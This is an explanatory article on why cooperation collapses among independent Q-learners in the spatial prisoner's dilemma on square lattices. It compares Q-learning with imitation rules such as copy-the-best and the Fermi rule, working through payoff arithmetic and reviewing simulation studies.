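# Independent Q-learning in the spatial prisoner's dilemma and why cooperation collapses on lattices

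## The game, the grid and the learning rule

The spatial prisoner's dilemma is a mathematical model of cooperation among neighbours. Players occupy the sites of a grid, and in every round each player either cooperates with its neighbours or defects, taking the benefit of their cooperation and giving nothing back. Researchers in biology, economics and statistical physics use such models to study how cooperation can last when each individual would earn more by defecting, at least in the short run.

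Every model of this kind needs a rule for how players change their behaviour. Under the traditional rule, imitation, a player compares its payoff with a neighbour's and may copy that neighbour's strategy. Newer work uses reinforcement learning, in which a player tries out actions and comes to favour those that have given it high payoffs. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, contrast the two as learning by watching others and learning from the consequences of one's own choices.

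Whether cooperation survives depends heavily on the learning rule. Players who imitate others can keep cooperation alive on a grid, because cooperators form clusters and meet mostly one another. When each player instead runs Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on its own payoffs alone, nearly all players usually end up defecting, as Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025) note in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers explain this collapse in different ways, and the explanations depend on small details of the model, such as what a player loses by cooperating with a defector and how much it can see of its neighbours.

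### Two versions of the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each player then does better by defecting, whatever the other does, because T > R and P > S. Yet if both defect, each receives less than if both had cooperated, because R > P. Most definitions also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

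Lattice studies mostly use one of two simplified versions. The table gives the payoff to the player whose move stands in the left-hand column.

| Player's move | Partner's move | General symbol | Weak prisoner's dilemma | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R | 1 | B − c |
| Cooperate | Defect | S | 0 | −c |
| Defect | Cooperate | T | b | B |
| Defect | Defect | P | 0 | 0 |

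In the donation game, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the partner a benefit B, with B larger than c. *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) describes the game with one donor and one recipient. On a grid, each player is both at once, which produces the payoffs above. With B = 2 and c = 1, the values in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), two cooperators earn 1 each, while a defector facing a cooperator earns 2 and leaves the cooperator with −1. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting saves c, whatever the partner does.

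The weak prisoner's dilemma has a single adjustable number, the temptation b, which lies between 1 and 2. Defecting raises a player's payoff from 1 to b against a cooperator, but both moves yield 0 against a defector, so the strict inequality P > S becomes an equality. Zheng and colleagues allow for this in their review by writing the condition as P ≥ S.

This tie affects what a player can learn from its payoffs alone. In the weak version, a player surrounded by defectors earns zero whether it cooperates or defects, so it has no reason to stop cooperating. In the donation game, the same player loses c for each defecting neighbour every time it cooperates, so it learns to stop.

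Some papers use a donation game under another name. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) use what they call the strong version of the dilemma. Each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 1 + c and the cooperator gets −c. This is a donation game with benefit B = 1 + c and cost c. Their standard value is c = 0.1, which makes the dilemma mild because the benefit is eleven times the cost. Results from this setting do not carry over directly to a weak dilemma with a high b, even though both games may be called "the prisoner's dilemma".

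### The grid

The players stand on a square lattice with L rows and L columns, one player to a site. The edges wrap around, so the two ends of each row are neighbours, as are the top and bottom of each column. Each player therefore has exactly four nearest neighbours (above, below, left and right), known as the von Neumann neighbourhood. Mangold and colleagues use a 100 by 100 lattice, which has 10,000 players and 20,000 neighbouring pairs. They also study lattices with empty sites, where some players have fewer than four neighbours or none.

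A player chooses one action per round and plays it against all four neighbours, so it cannot cooperate with one and defect against another. Its payoff for the round is the sum over the four games, which depends on its own action and the number of neighbours that cooperate. The next table gives these payoffs for b = 1.4 in the weak version and for B = 2, c = 1 in the donation game.

| Cooperating neighbours | Weak: cooperate | Weak: defect | Donation: cooperate | Donation: defect |
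|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.6 | 4 | 8 |

In the donation game, the immediate gain from defecting is 4c, however many neighbours cooperate. In the weak version, it is b − 1 times the number of cooperating neighbours, so it rises from 0 when none cooperate to 1.6 when all four do. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out this stronger temptation to exploit more cooperative neighbourhoods in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*.

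### The Q-table and the update rule

Q-learning equips each player with a table of numbers. The rows are the situations, or states, that the player can tell apart, and the columns are the actions open to it. Each entry, written Q(s, a), is the player's current estimate of all the payoff it can expect, now and later, if it takes action a in state s. In the simplest version the state is the player's own previous action, and the table has four entries:

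| State | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | Q(C, C) | Q(C, D) |
| Defected last time | Q(D, C) | Q(D, D) |

The player takes the action with the higher value in the table's row for its current state. With a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it instead picks one of the two actions at random. Without this ε-greedy rule, a player could settle early on one action and never learn the other's payoff. Since a random pick gives the lower-valued action half the time, a player with an exploration rate of 0.02 takes that action about once in a hundred turns.

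After the action and the payoff comes the learning. The player changes one entry of its table, the one for the state it was in and the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the payoff just received and s′ is the player's new state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the larger of the two values in that state's row, which is the player's estimate of the best it can do from there. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much future payoffs count; at γ = 0, only the present round matters. A payoff of 1 per round forever, starting now, has a total discounted value of 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 when γ = 0.8 and 10 when γ = 0.9.

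The learning rate α sets how much the new evidence in the brackets counts relative to the old value. When α = 0.75, as in Mangold and colleagues' simulations of players who do not move, three quarters of the updated value comes from the latest experience, and anything learned ten updates earlier carries almost no weight. When α = 0.1, as in Ku and colleagues' model, an old value still carries about 35 per cent of its weight after ten updates. Learners with a high α react quickly when their neighbours change behaviour, but they also react to every chance event.

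The Q-value gap, the learned value of cooperating minus that of defecting in a given state, summarizes the table. A player with a positive gap cooperates unless it explores. Ku and colleagues average this gap over the whole population, and they warn that the average can be negative even when a minority of players prefer to cooperate.

### One update by hand

Take a player in the weak dilemma whose four entries are all 0, who cooperated last time and who has four cooperating neighbours. Let α = 0.75 and γ = 0.8. The player cooperates again and earns 4. Its new state is "cooperated last time", and the best value in that row is still 0, so

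Q(C, C) = 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × (4 + 0.8 × 0) = 3.

In the following round everyone acts as before. The payoff is 4 again, but the row for the new state now contains a 3:

Q(C, C) = 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (4 + 0.8 × 3) = 0.75 + 4.8 = 5.55.

The value has passed 4, the highest payoff for cooperating in one round, because it now includes estimated payoffs from later rounds. A third repetition raises it to about 7.72. If nothing changed, it would approach 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20. Each round would close 15 per cent of the remaining distance, so the value would take 19 rounds to come within 1 of the limit.

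Suppose that after the second round the player defects by chance, with b = 1.4. It earns 5.6, more than it has earned in any round of cooperation. Its new state is "defected last time", where both entries are still 0, so Q(C, D) = 0.75 × 5.6 = 4.2. The Q-value gap after cooperating is 5.55 − 4.2 = 1.35. It still favours cooperation, despite the lower payoff, because Q(C, C) already includes some expected future payoff and Q(C, D) does not yet. This advantage may not last. If the neighbours kept cooperating regardless, permanent defection would be worth 5.6/(1 − 0.8) = 28, against 20 for permanent cooperation.

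The same arithmetic gives a quite different result for a player among four defectors. In the weak dilemma both actions have a payoff of 0, so every update leaves a table of zeros unchanged and the player never forms a preference. Its choice then depends on how the program breaks ties, which descriptions of these models tend to leave out. Mangold and colleagues remark that isolated players on their sparsely filled lattices in effect flip a coin each round, which suggests random tie-breaking. In the donation game with c = 1, cooperating once among four defectors breaks the tie by lowering the corresponding entry from 0 to −3.

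### What a learner can observe

The update rule is the same for any definition of the state, but the definition determines which behaviours a player can learn. A self-regarding learner's state is only its own previous action, so its Q-table has two rows, and it can prefer either action in each. This gives four fixed policies: always cooperate, always defect, repeat the previous action, or alternate. None of them responds to what a neighbour has just done. Neighbours affect such a player only through its payoff, which changes the values in its table and may eventually reverse a preference.

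The state in a two-by-two Q-table can be either the player's own last action or the opponent's. Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) studied both versions in pairs of players in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*. When the state is the opponent's last action, the table can represent tit-for-tat, the classic strategy of reciprocity, which cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection. A self-regarding learner, whose state is its own last action, cannot represent this strategy, although its table is the same size.

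On a grid, a learner that observes its neighbours usually counts how many of them cooperated. In Ku and colleagues' model, the state is this count for the last round, so the Q-table of a player with four neighbours has five rows, from 0 to 4, and ten entries. The player can learn any of 32 policies, such as "cooperate if at least two neighbours did". *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024) uses six rows because its count includes the player itself. A total of three can then mean a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours or a defector with three, and the player has to treat both situations alike. Each round updates only one entry, so a table with ten entries takes longer to fill with reliable values than one with four, and a row for a rare situation may hardly change at all.

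Mangold and colleagues use the term "independent multi-agent Q-learning", which they consider more established, for the algorithm that others call self-regarding. It is clearer to distinguish independent learning from self-regarding learning. Learning is independent when each player keeps its own table, updates it from its own reward and treats the other players as part of the environment. A learner that observes its neighbours is also independent in this sense, but it has more information when it chooses an action.

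### One round from start to finish

Each player begins the simulation with a table of starting values and a random first action, so about half the population cooperates at first. Each round then runs as follows for a self-regarding learner.

1. The player reads the row for its previous action and chooses: at random with probability ε, otherwise the action with the higher value.
2. It plays that action against its four neighbours and collects the summed payoff.
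3. It updates the entry for the old state and the chosen action.
4. The chosen action becomes its new state.

Programs differ in whether players go through these steps one at a time or all together. In Mangold and colleagues' asynchronous scheme, the program draws one player at random and takes it through the four steps against its neighbours' current actions before drawing again. On a lattice of L by L sites, L² draws make up one Monte Carlo step, the unit of time. Each player gets one turn per Monte Carlo step on average, but because the draws are random, about 37 per cent of players get no turn in a given Monte Carlo step and some get several. A cooperator's income falls as soon as a neighbour switches to defection, but the cooperator learns nothing from the loss until its next turn.

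Ku and colleagues update all players synchronously. In each round, all players choose actions based on the previous round, then all collect payoffs, and then all revise their Q-tables. Each player therefore chooses without seeing its neighbours' current actions.

Ku and colleagues also average the payoff over the neighbours instead of adding it up. On a full lattice, where every agent has four neighbours, this divides every payoff by four. If the table starts at zero, all its values are also divided by four, and the ranking of the two actions, which is all that the ε-greedy rule uses, stays the same. But Ku and colleagues start their tables with random values between 0 and 1, so how long those arbitrary first preferences persist depends on the size of the payoffs.

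The main result of a simulation is the cooperation level f_C, the fraction of players who cooperate, averaged over the last part of the run, after the early fluctuations have passed. If every player prefers defection, f_C is still ε/2 because of exploration, or 0.01 when ε = 0.02. The settings below are from three of the models described so far. Players in Li and colleagues' model also have reputations, but they become plain self-regarding learners when the weight on reputation is zero and the exploration rate is fixed.

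| | Mangold and colleagues (full lattice, no movement) | Li and colleagues | Ku and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Weak dilemma | Weak dilemma | Donation game, c = 0.1, B = 1.1 |
| Lattice | 100 × 100 | 200 × 200 | 50 × 50 |
| State | Own last action | Own last action | Number of cooperating neighbours |
| Updating | One at a time | One at a time | All at once |
| Starting values | 0 | 0 | Random, 0 to 1 |
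| α, γ, ε | 0.75, 0.8, 0.02 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.02 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.01 |
| Length of run | 20,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 2,000,000 rounds |
| Part averaged for f_C | Last 2,000 | Last 5,000 | Last 10,000 |

The right-hand column differs from the other two in almost every row. A difference in cooperation between Ku and colleagues' players and the self-regarding ones could therefore come from what the players observe, but it could equally come from a milder game, slower learning or greater weight on future rewards.

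### Where independent Q-learning comes from

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989 as a method for a single agent that does not know in advance how its world works. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the learned values converge with probability 1 to the optimal ones, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks so that the successive rates add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number. The proof also assumes a Markov world, in which the average reward and the probability of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and action, and never change.

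Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put several such learners into one world, where hunters on a small grid learned to catch randomly moving prey. Tan compared hunters who shared what they saw, their past episodes or their learned policies with a benchmark of independent hunters. Sharing usually helped, but when the hunters could see only a short distance, sharing sightings slowed their training. Tan concluded that extra information helps only if it is relevant and sufficient. Because the hunters had no conflict of interest, the experiment did not show what independent learners would do in a dilemma.

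Sandholm and Crites (1996) studied that case with two players in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. All their Q-learners learned to play optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat opponent. They had much more trouble against another learner, partly because the opponent kept adapting, which changed the environment. Learners with longer histories and longer exploration periods did best.

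A player on the lattice has four such opponents, each with three further neighbours of its own. The payoff from cooperating depends on what those players have learned and can change as they keep learning, so the Markov assumption fails. The constant learning rate breaks another of the theorem's conditions, although it is a sensible choice when old payoffs are a poor guide to new ones. Exploration still ensures that players keep trying both actions, but that is not enough to restore the guarantee. Mangold and colleagues acknowledge that the single-agent proof no longer applies when many agents learn at once. Researchers have therefore had to run simulations to find out what 10,000 of these players end up doing.

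## How cooperators survive when players copy their neighbours

The collapse of cooperation among Q-learners was surprising because cooperators can survive on the same kind of grid when players imitate their neighbours. In the imitation models, each player always cooperates or always defects until it copies a neighbour with the other strategy. Whether cooperators survive depends heavily on how the copying works, so the contrast with Q-learning is weaker than it first appears.

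### Copying the best neighbour

Martin Nowak and Robert May published the founding result in *Nature* in 1992. In their model, each player plays the weak prisoner's dilemma with all its neighbours and adds up its payoffs. It then adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours, with all players updating at the same time. Only the starting pattern is random.

In *Evolutionary Dynamics*, Nowak (2006) works through a version with eight neighbours, including diagonal ones, on a 100 by 100 grid. When b is below 8/5, most players end up cooperating, and the remaining defectors form thin lines and small patches. Between 8/5 and 5/3, clusters of cooperators keep growing, colliding and breaking up, while the share of cooperators stays close to 30 per cent. Above 5/3, defectors occupy most of the grid, and only a few static clusters of cooperators remain. Below 8/5 and above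 5/3, the final share of cooperators depends strongly on the starting pattern.

Both limits come from counting neighbours. On a long straight boundary, a defector touches three cooperators and earns 3b, while the cooperator opposite touches five cooperators and earns 5. The defector therefore copies the cooperator as long as b is below 5/3. At the corner of a square block of defectors, a defector touches five cooperators and earns 5b. When b is above 8/5, that is more than 8, the most any cooperator can earn, so defection spreads from the corners. When b is between 8/5 and 5/3, cooperators therefore advance along straight boundaries but lose ground at the corners of defector blocks.

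All payoffs are whole numbers or whole multiples of b, so the outcome can change only at values of b where one total overtakes another. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) describes the final share of cooperators as a staircase, changing in steps as the temptation rises. Defectors cannot break into a rectangular block of cooperators at least three players wide until b reaches 8/3. In a three-by-three block, the central player earns 8, while the best-placed defector outside earns only 3b. The other cooperators are all neighbours of the central player, so they keep copying it as long as 3b is less than 8.

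### The arithmetic with four neighbours

The Q-learning models in the previous section use four neighbours, which leaves fewer cases to count.

| Position | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperator with four cooperating neighbours | 4 |
| Cooperator on a straight boundary | 3 |
| Defector on a straight boundary | b |
| Defector touching two cooperators | 2b |
| Defector touching three cooperators | 3b |
| Lone defector inside a cluster | 4b |

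Suppose cooperators fill one side of a straight boundary and defectors the other. A defector on the boundary has one cooperating neighbour and earns b. That neighbour earns 3, so the defector copies it. The cooperator has no reason to copy the defector, because the cooperator behind it earns 4. If everyone updates at once, the boundary moves one row into the defectors' territory, and the new cooperators then also earn 3.

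If a defector switched to cooperation alone, its payoff would fall from b to 1, because its only cooperating neighbour would be the one it copied. A player learning from its own payoffs compares these two values. An imitator switches because of what its neighbour earns, whether or not it can earn the same.

Cooperators need to start in a large enough group to survive. A lone cooperator earns 0 and disappears. Two side by side earn 1 each, less than the b earned by each neighbouring defector, so they disappear too. In a two-by-two square, each cooperator earns 2. Each defector next to the square touches only one cooperator and earns b, so the square grows along its sides as long as b is below 2.

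A lone defector inside a cluster of cooperators has the advantage. It earns 4b, while its four neighbours earn 3 each. Their other neighbours cooperate and earn 4, which is less than 4b, so all four copy the defector. The original defector then has only defecting neighbours and earns 0. Each of the four new defectors touches three cooperators and earns 3b. The cooperators next to them compare 3b with the 4 that cooperators farther out earn. If b is below 4/3, they keep cooperating and the patch of defectors stops growing at five, but if b is higher, the patch keeps growing.

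Yang, Rong and Wang (2015), in *Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, simulated this four-neighbour game on grids of up to 1,600 by 1,600 players. Players updated one at a time in random order, each copying the best scorer among its neighbours and itself. They found that the conditions for a single connected cluster of cooperators to stretch across the grid change at b = 4/3, 3/2 and 2.

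Below 4/3, a large cluster of cooperators forms if more than about 75.5 per cent of players cooperate at the start. Between 4/3 and 3/2, even one initial defector prevents a large cluster from forming. Defection spreads from that player across the grid in a net, and many small clusters of cooperators survive in the gaps. Between 3/2 and 2, a large cluster can form again, but about 95.5 per cent of players must cooperate at the start. Above 2, a single initial defector is enough to wipe out cooperation.

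The payoffs may explain why a higher temptation makes large clusters possible again. When b is above 4/3, a chain of defectors grows at its ends, where a defector touches three cooperators and earns 3b, more than any cooperator. A defector in the middle of the chain touches two cooperators and earns 2b. If b is below 3/2, this is less than the 3 that the cooperators beside it earn, so the defector switches to cooperation. The chain then breaks, and defection can spread from each new end. If b is above 3/2, the defectors in the middle keep defecting, and the chain grows only at its original ends, where growth can stop. Once b passes 2, a defector touching just two cooperators earns more than 4, so defection can spread from any kink in a boundary.

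Kinks are common when players update one at a time, because a straight boundary no longer advances as a whole row. Nowak notes more generally that randomness disturbs straight boundaries and that irregular ones favour defectors.

### Copying with noise: the Fermi rule

Under a second common rule, a player looks at one neighbour at a time and sometimes makes mistakes. Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, had a randomly chosen player x pick one of its neighbours, y, at random. Player x then adopts y's strategy with probability

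W = 1 / (1 + exp[(Π_x − Π_y)/K])

Here Π_x and Π_y are the two players' total payoffs, and K is the amount of noise. The rule is named after the Fermi–Dirac distribution in physics, which has the same form. If the payoffs are equal, x copies y half the time. When K is small, x nearly always copies a neighbour with a higher payoff and hardly ever copies one with a lower payoff. When K is very large, the probability of copying is close to one half whatever the payoffs are.

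On the same straight boundary, with b = 1.4 and K = 0.5, a defector earns 1.4 and the cooperator opposite earns 3. If the defector compares itself with that cooperator, it switches to cooperation with a probability of 96 per cent. If the cooperator makes the comparison, it switches to defection with a probability of 4 per cent. At K = 0.1, the defector is practically certain to switch.

Szabó and Tőke ran this model on grids of between 200 by 200 and 1,000 by 1,000 players. At K = 0.5, cooperators took over completely when b was below about 1.27 and died out when it was above 1.66. Between those values, the two strategies coexisted. At K = 0.1, cooperators survived up to b = 1.85, and at b = 1.4 they made up slightly more than half the population. When b was close to the upper limit, the last cooperators lived in scattered colonies that drifted, merged, split and sometimes vanished.

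These limits do not apply to the game that the Q-learners play, because each player in Szabó and Tőke's model also plays a round against itself, which gives cooperators one extra point and defectors none. The extra point matters most once a lone defector inside a cluster has converted one neighbour. The two defectors then earn 3b each. Without self-play, a cooperator next to one of them earns 3, which is less than 3b for any b above 1, so defection tends to spread further. With self-play, the cooperator earns 4, which is more than 3b as long as b is below 4/3.

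Cooperators survive up to a much lower b when players don't play against themselves. Shen, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*, studied players who can also leave the game for a small fixed payoff. When that payoff is zero, the model reduces to cooperators and defectors in the weak dilemma, with four neighbours and no self-play. In that case, at K = 0.1, cooperators survive only up to a b of about 1.04, above which defectors take over the grid.

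Changing the noise level K does not rescue cooperators. *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, 2005) maps the highest temptation b at which cooperators survive for many values of K. On the square lattice, this limit peaks at K of about 0.32. It falls to 1 as K approaches zero or infinity, which means that cooperators cannot survive any temptation to defect.

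| Copying rule | Self-play | Cooperators can survive up to |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the best neighbour (Yang and colleagues) | No | b = 2 |
| Fermi, K = 0.1 (Szabó and Tőke) | Yes | b = 1.85 |
| Fermi, K = 0.5 (Szabó and Tőke) | Yes | b = 1.66 |
| Fermi, K = 0.1 (Shen and colleagues) | No | b ≈ 1.04 |

The first and last rows describe the same game on the same kind of grid, so the copying rule must account for the gap. Under copy-the-best, a cooperator at the edge of a cluster keeps cooperating as long as one of its cooperating neighbours earns more than all of its defecting neighbours. Under the Fermi rule, it may copy a high-earning defector if it happens to compare itself with one that round, whatever its cooperating neighbours earn. *Cooperation on the monte carlo rule Prison's dilemma game on the grid* (2019) compares the two rules at b = 1.10 and reports far more cooperation under copy-the-best.

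At b = 1.4, some cooperation survives among players who copy their best neighbour. It dies out among Fermi imitators without self-play, at least at K = 0.1, and they play the same four-neighbour game as the self-regarding learners described earlier. If a population of Q-learners ends up defecting at b = 1.4, the result is therefore surprising only in comparison with players who copy their best neighbour, since the Fermi imitators end up defecting too.

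### What the mechanism requires

Researchers call the survival of cooperators through clustering network reciprocity, or spatial reciprocity in Nowak's book. It depends on where players stand. Suppose that players met random partners instead of fixed neighbours, four per round, and that a share ρ of the population cooperated. Cooperators would earn U_C = 4ρ on average and defectors U_D = 4ρb. Under the Fermi rule, Szabó and colleagues show, the share of cooperators would then change at the rate

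dρ/dt = −ρ(1 − ρ) tanh[(U_D − U_C)/2K]

Since U_D is larger than U_C whenever anyone cooperates, the rate is negative and cooperators die out at any noise level. On a grid, cooperators can survive because they have more cooperating neighbours than the average player. Copying helps produce this pattern because a player who starts cooperating by copying a neighbour has at least one cooperating neighbour.

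The mechanism therefore works only if strategies spread locally and players compare their payoffs with those of others, so that a defector can respond to a neighbour's higher payoff. A self-regarding Q-learner neither compares payoffs nor copies its neighbours' strategies, unless the modeller adds copying to its actions.

Wu and Wang (2007), in *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods*, tested the second requirement by separating the players one plays with from those one can copy. Their players played a donation game with four neighbours and used the Fermi rule with a noise of 0.1, but could copy players from a wider circle. When that circle was the whole population and players updated one at a time, cooperators died out at any positive cost. When everyone updated together, cooperators could persist, but only at very low costs. Letting players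 copy only their nearest and next-nearest neighbours, however, raised cooperation markedly. Copying can thus reach somewhat beyond a player's own partners, as long as it remains fairly local.

Wu and Wang measure the severity of the dilemma by r = c/(B − c), the cost of cooperating relative to its net benefit. In one of their settings, where players could copy from a wider group, defectors already dominated at r = 0.028. In Ku and colleagues' donation game, r is 0.1, so even a benefit eleven times the cost is probably too small to sustain cooperation among Fermi imitators on this grid.

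It is enough under another copying rule. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, review a model in which a randomly chosen player gives up its strategy and takes over one from a neighbour, with better-paid neighbours slightly more likely to serve as the model. Payoffs have only a weak influence, and players occasionally switch at random. In a large population where everyone has k neighbours, cooperators are then more common than defectors on average if

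σR + S > T + σP, with σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1)

In a large population with random meetings, σ is 1 and the condition fails for every prisoner's dilemma in the previous section. With four neighbours, σ is 5/3, which gives extra weight to encounters between players with the same strategy. For the donation game, the condition becomes (5/3)(B − c) − c > B, or B > 4c. Ku and colleagues' game easily meets this condition, but a game with B = 2 and c = 1 does not. For the weak dilemma, the condition is b < 5/3. A grid alone therefore does not determine whether cooperation survives among imitators, and the copying rule has to be stated in any comparison with Q-learning.

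### Whether people copy success

To copy successful neighbours, people have to know what those neighbours earn. Zheng and colleagues argue in their review that this is often unrealistic, because people usually see what others do but not what they gain by it. The experimental evidence they cite is mixed. Traulsen and colleagues (2010) could attribute about 62 per cent of the strategy choices in a behavioural experiment to imitation. Grujić and colleagues (2014) found that people often responded to their neighbours' actions rather than to their payoffs.

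A figure such as 62 per cent is hard to interpret when there are only two actions, because a player choosing at random will often match the best neighbour by chance. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010) makes this point about its own data, in which more than 70 per cent of actions were consistent with copying the best neighbour. The researchers designed the experiment to resemble Nowak and May's simulations as closely as possible. In it, according to *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, 169 engineering students in Madrid played the weak dilemma with eight neighbours each. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents and defecting against a cooperator paid 10, so b was about 1.43.

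The researchers then simulated copy-the-best players with the same payoffs and the same 13-by-13 grid size. Depending on the starting pattern, cooperation either vanished or became almost universal. It never settled at the students' level. This result is stronger evidence against copy-the-best than the percentage of matching actions is for it. However, the researchers note that the students' memory of earlier rounds, which the simulated players lacked, might also explain the difference.

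In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the decisions of 400 people who played on a square lattice, some with fixed neighbours and others with neighbours who changed every round. They wrote that cooperation in such experiments is substantially lower than the theoretical models predict. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) judged that there was still little to no evidence that people playing on networks copy more successful opponents.

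In biology, copying can stand for reproduction, so these doubts do not apply. A successful individual's offspring take over a neighbouring site, and nobody needs to know anyone's payoff. For human behaviour, the doubts are a good reason to try models in which players learn from their own experience. If people respond mainly to what their neighbours did, the closest of these models is a neighbour-observing learner, not a self-regarding one.

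## What simulations of self-regarding learners have found

When self-regarding learners occupy every site of a square lattice, most end up defecting. Researchers describe this as a failure or collapse of cooperation, but the outcomes differ between simulations. In some, players cooperate only as a result of exploration, while in others a minority of cooperators persists even when the temptation is high, so a single explanation may not account for both results.

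### How far cooperation can fall

Because of exploration, the cooperation level cannot settle below ε/2. More generally, if players' tables favour cooperation in a share p of all choices, then

f_C = (1 − ε)p + ε/2

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) use this relation in *Oscillatory evolution of collective behavior in evolutionary games played with reinforcement learning* to find the lowest level their players can reach.

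With ε = 0.02, this floor is 1 per cent, or 100 cooperators among 10,000 players. That number would typically vary by only about 10 between counts by chance, so a level of 3 per cent would stand out.

Cooperation has collapsed fully when f_C settles at ε/2, and partially when it settles at a low level above ε/2. If that level hardly changes as the temptation rises further, the curve of cooperation against temptation ends in a plateau.

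A decline in cooperation during a run is not enough to distinguish collapse from partial cooperation. About half the players cooperate at first, so cooperation would fall even in a run that ended with a third of the players cooperating.

Cooperation may recover after it collapses. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, describe runs in which cooperation stayed near one half for about 10,000 steps, dropped until almost everyone defected, and recovered after about 100,000 steps. If these runs had been stopped early, they would have been reported as full collapses. In other runs with the same temptation, cooperation never recovered. The players in this study observe their neighbours and respond to reputation, so self-regarding learners may not behave this way.

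### The fully occupied lattice

Mangold and colleagues give the clearest description of plain self-regarding learners. They varied the temptation, b, between 1 and 2 and averaged ten runs. Cooperation was lower on the full lattice than on lattices with empty sites, but it did not fall to zero as b increased. The population settled into a mixture of cooperators and defectors. They attribute this to players learning that nobody earns anything when everyone defects. They plot the cooperation levels but don't give numbers in the text.

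The same researchers write that simulations of this kind typically end in "the dominance of defectors". This is compatible with their own result, since defectors can form a large majority without being the whole population. Their result is therefore probably a partial collapse of cooperation. The absence of zeros cannot establish this alone, because exploration keeps cooperation at 0.01 or above at every b. However, they describe a stable mixture, which suggests that the actual level is higher.

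Mangold and colleagues contrast this persistence with the Fermi rule, under which cooperators disappear once b passes a threshold, b_cr. According to *Cooperation on the monte carlo rule Prison's dilemma game on the grid*, the share of cooperators just below b_cr is proportional to a power of b_cr − b, so it falls smoothly to zero as b approaches the threshold. At b = 1.4, far above the threshold of about 1.04 that Shen and colleagues found, cooperators would survive among self-regarding learners but not among Fermi imitators.

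Part of this contrast comes from exploration. An imitator can only adopt a strategy that a neighbour already has, so cooperation cannot return after the last cooperator disappears. A Q-learner keeps trying cooperation throughout the simulation. If Fermi imitators also chose at random 2 per cent of the time, their cooperation level could not fall below 0.01 either. A fair comparison would give both kinds of player the same amount of random behaviour.

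The contrast between self-regarding learners and imitators also depends on the copying rule. Mangold and colleagues write that cooperation quickly goes to zero among players who copy their best neighbour, as it does under the Fermi rule. But in the four-neighbour simulations by Yang, Rong and Wang, some cooperators survived up to b = 2 when players copied their best neighbour. Self-regarding learners therefore resist temptation better than Fermi imitators, but not necessarily better than players who copy their best neighbour.

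Li and colleagues nearly repeat the experiment. The main differences are that their lattice has four times as many players and their runs are five times as long. Most of their comparisons, however, give reputation a weight of 0.6 in the reward, even in the case they label the baseline. They simulate plain self-regarding learners only in a separate test at b = 1.6.

When Li and colleagues made players with better reputations than their neighbours explore more, and those with worse reputations explore less, cooperation fell below the level of the plain learners. This suggests indirectly that cooperation among the plain learners had collapsed only partially, since there was still room for it to fall. In the same model, larger lattices and different initial shares of cooperators did not change the final levels of cooperation. Under copy-the-best, by contrast, the starting pattern can determine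 whether cooperation survives.

In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated self-regarding learners who all update at once. Each player's reward combines the game payoff with a reputation score, and players are plain self-regarding learners when reputation has zero weight. The program divides each payoff by 4b, the highest possible total. This scaling does not affect the plain learners' choices because their Q-tables start at zero.

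Du and colleagues report low cooperation among plain learners with a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.95 and an exploration rate of 0.01. In their pictures of the lattice for α = 0.8, γ = 0.6 and b = 1.05, the lattice stays mottled to the end of the run, with unstable boundaries between cooperators and defectors. If cooperation came only from exploration, about one site in 200 would hold a cooperator at any moment, and the lattice would look almost uniform. The mottled pattern therefore suggests much more cooperation than exploration alone would produce, although the temptation to defect is very small at b = 1.05.

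Du and colleagues also describe cooperation as low when α = 0. In that run, the players' tables stay at zero whatever happens, so half the players would cooperate if the program broke ties at random. "Low" could therefore mean a few per cent or something much closer to one half.

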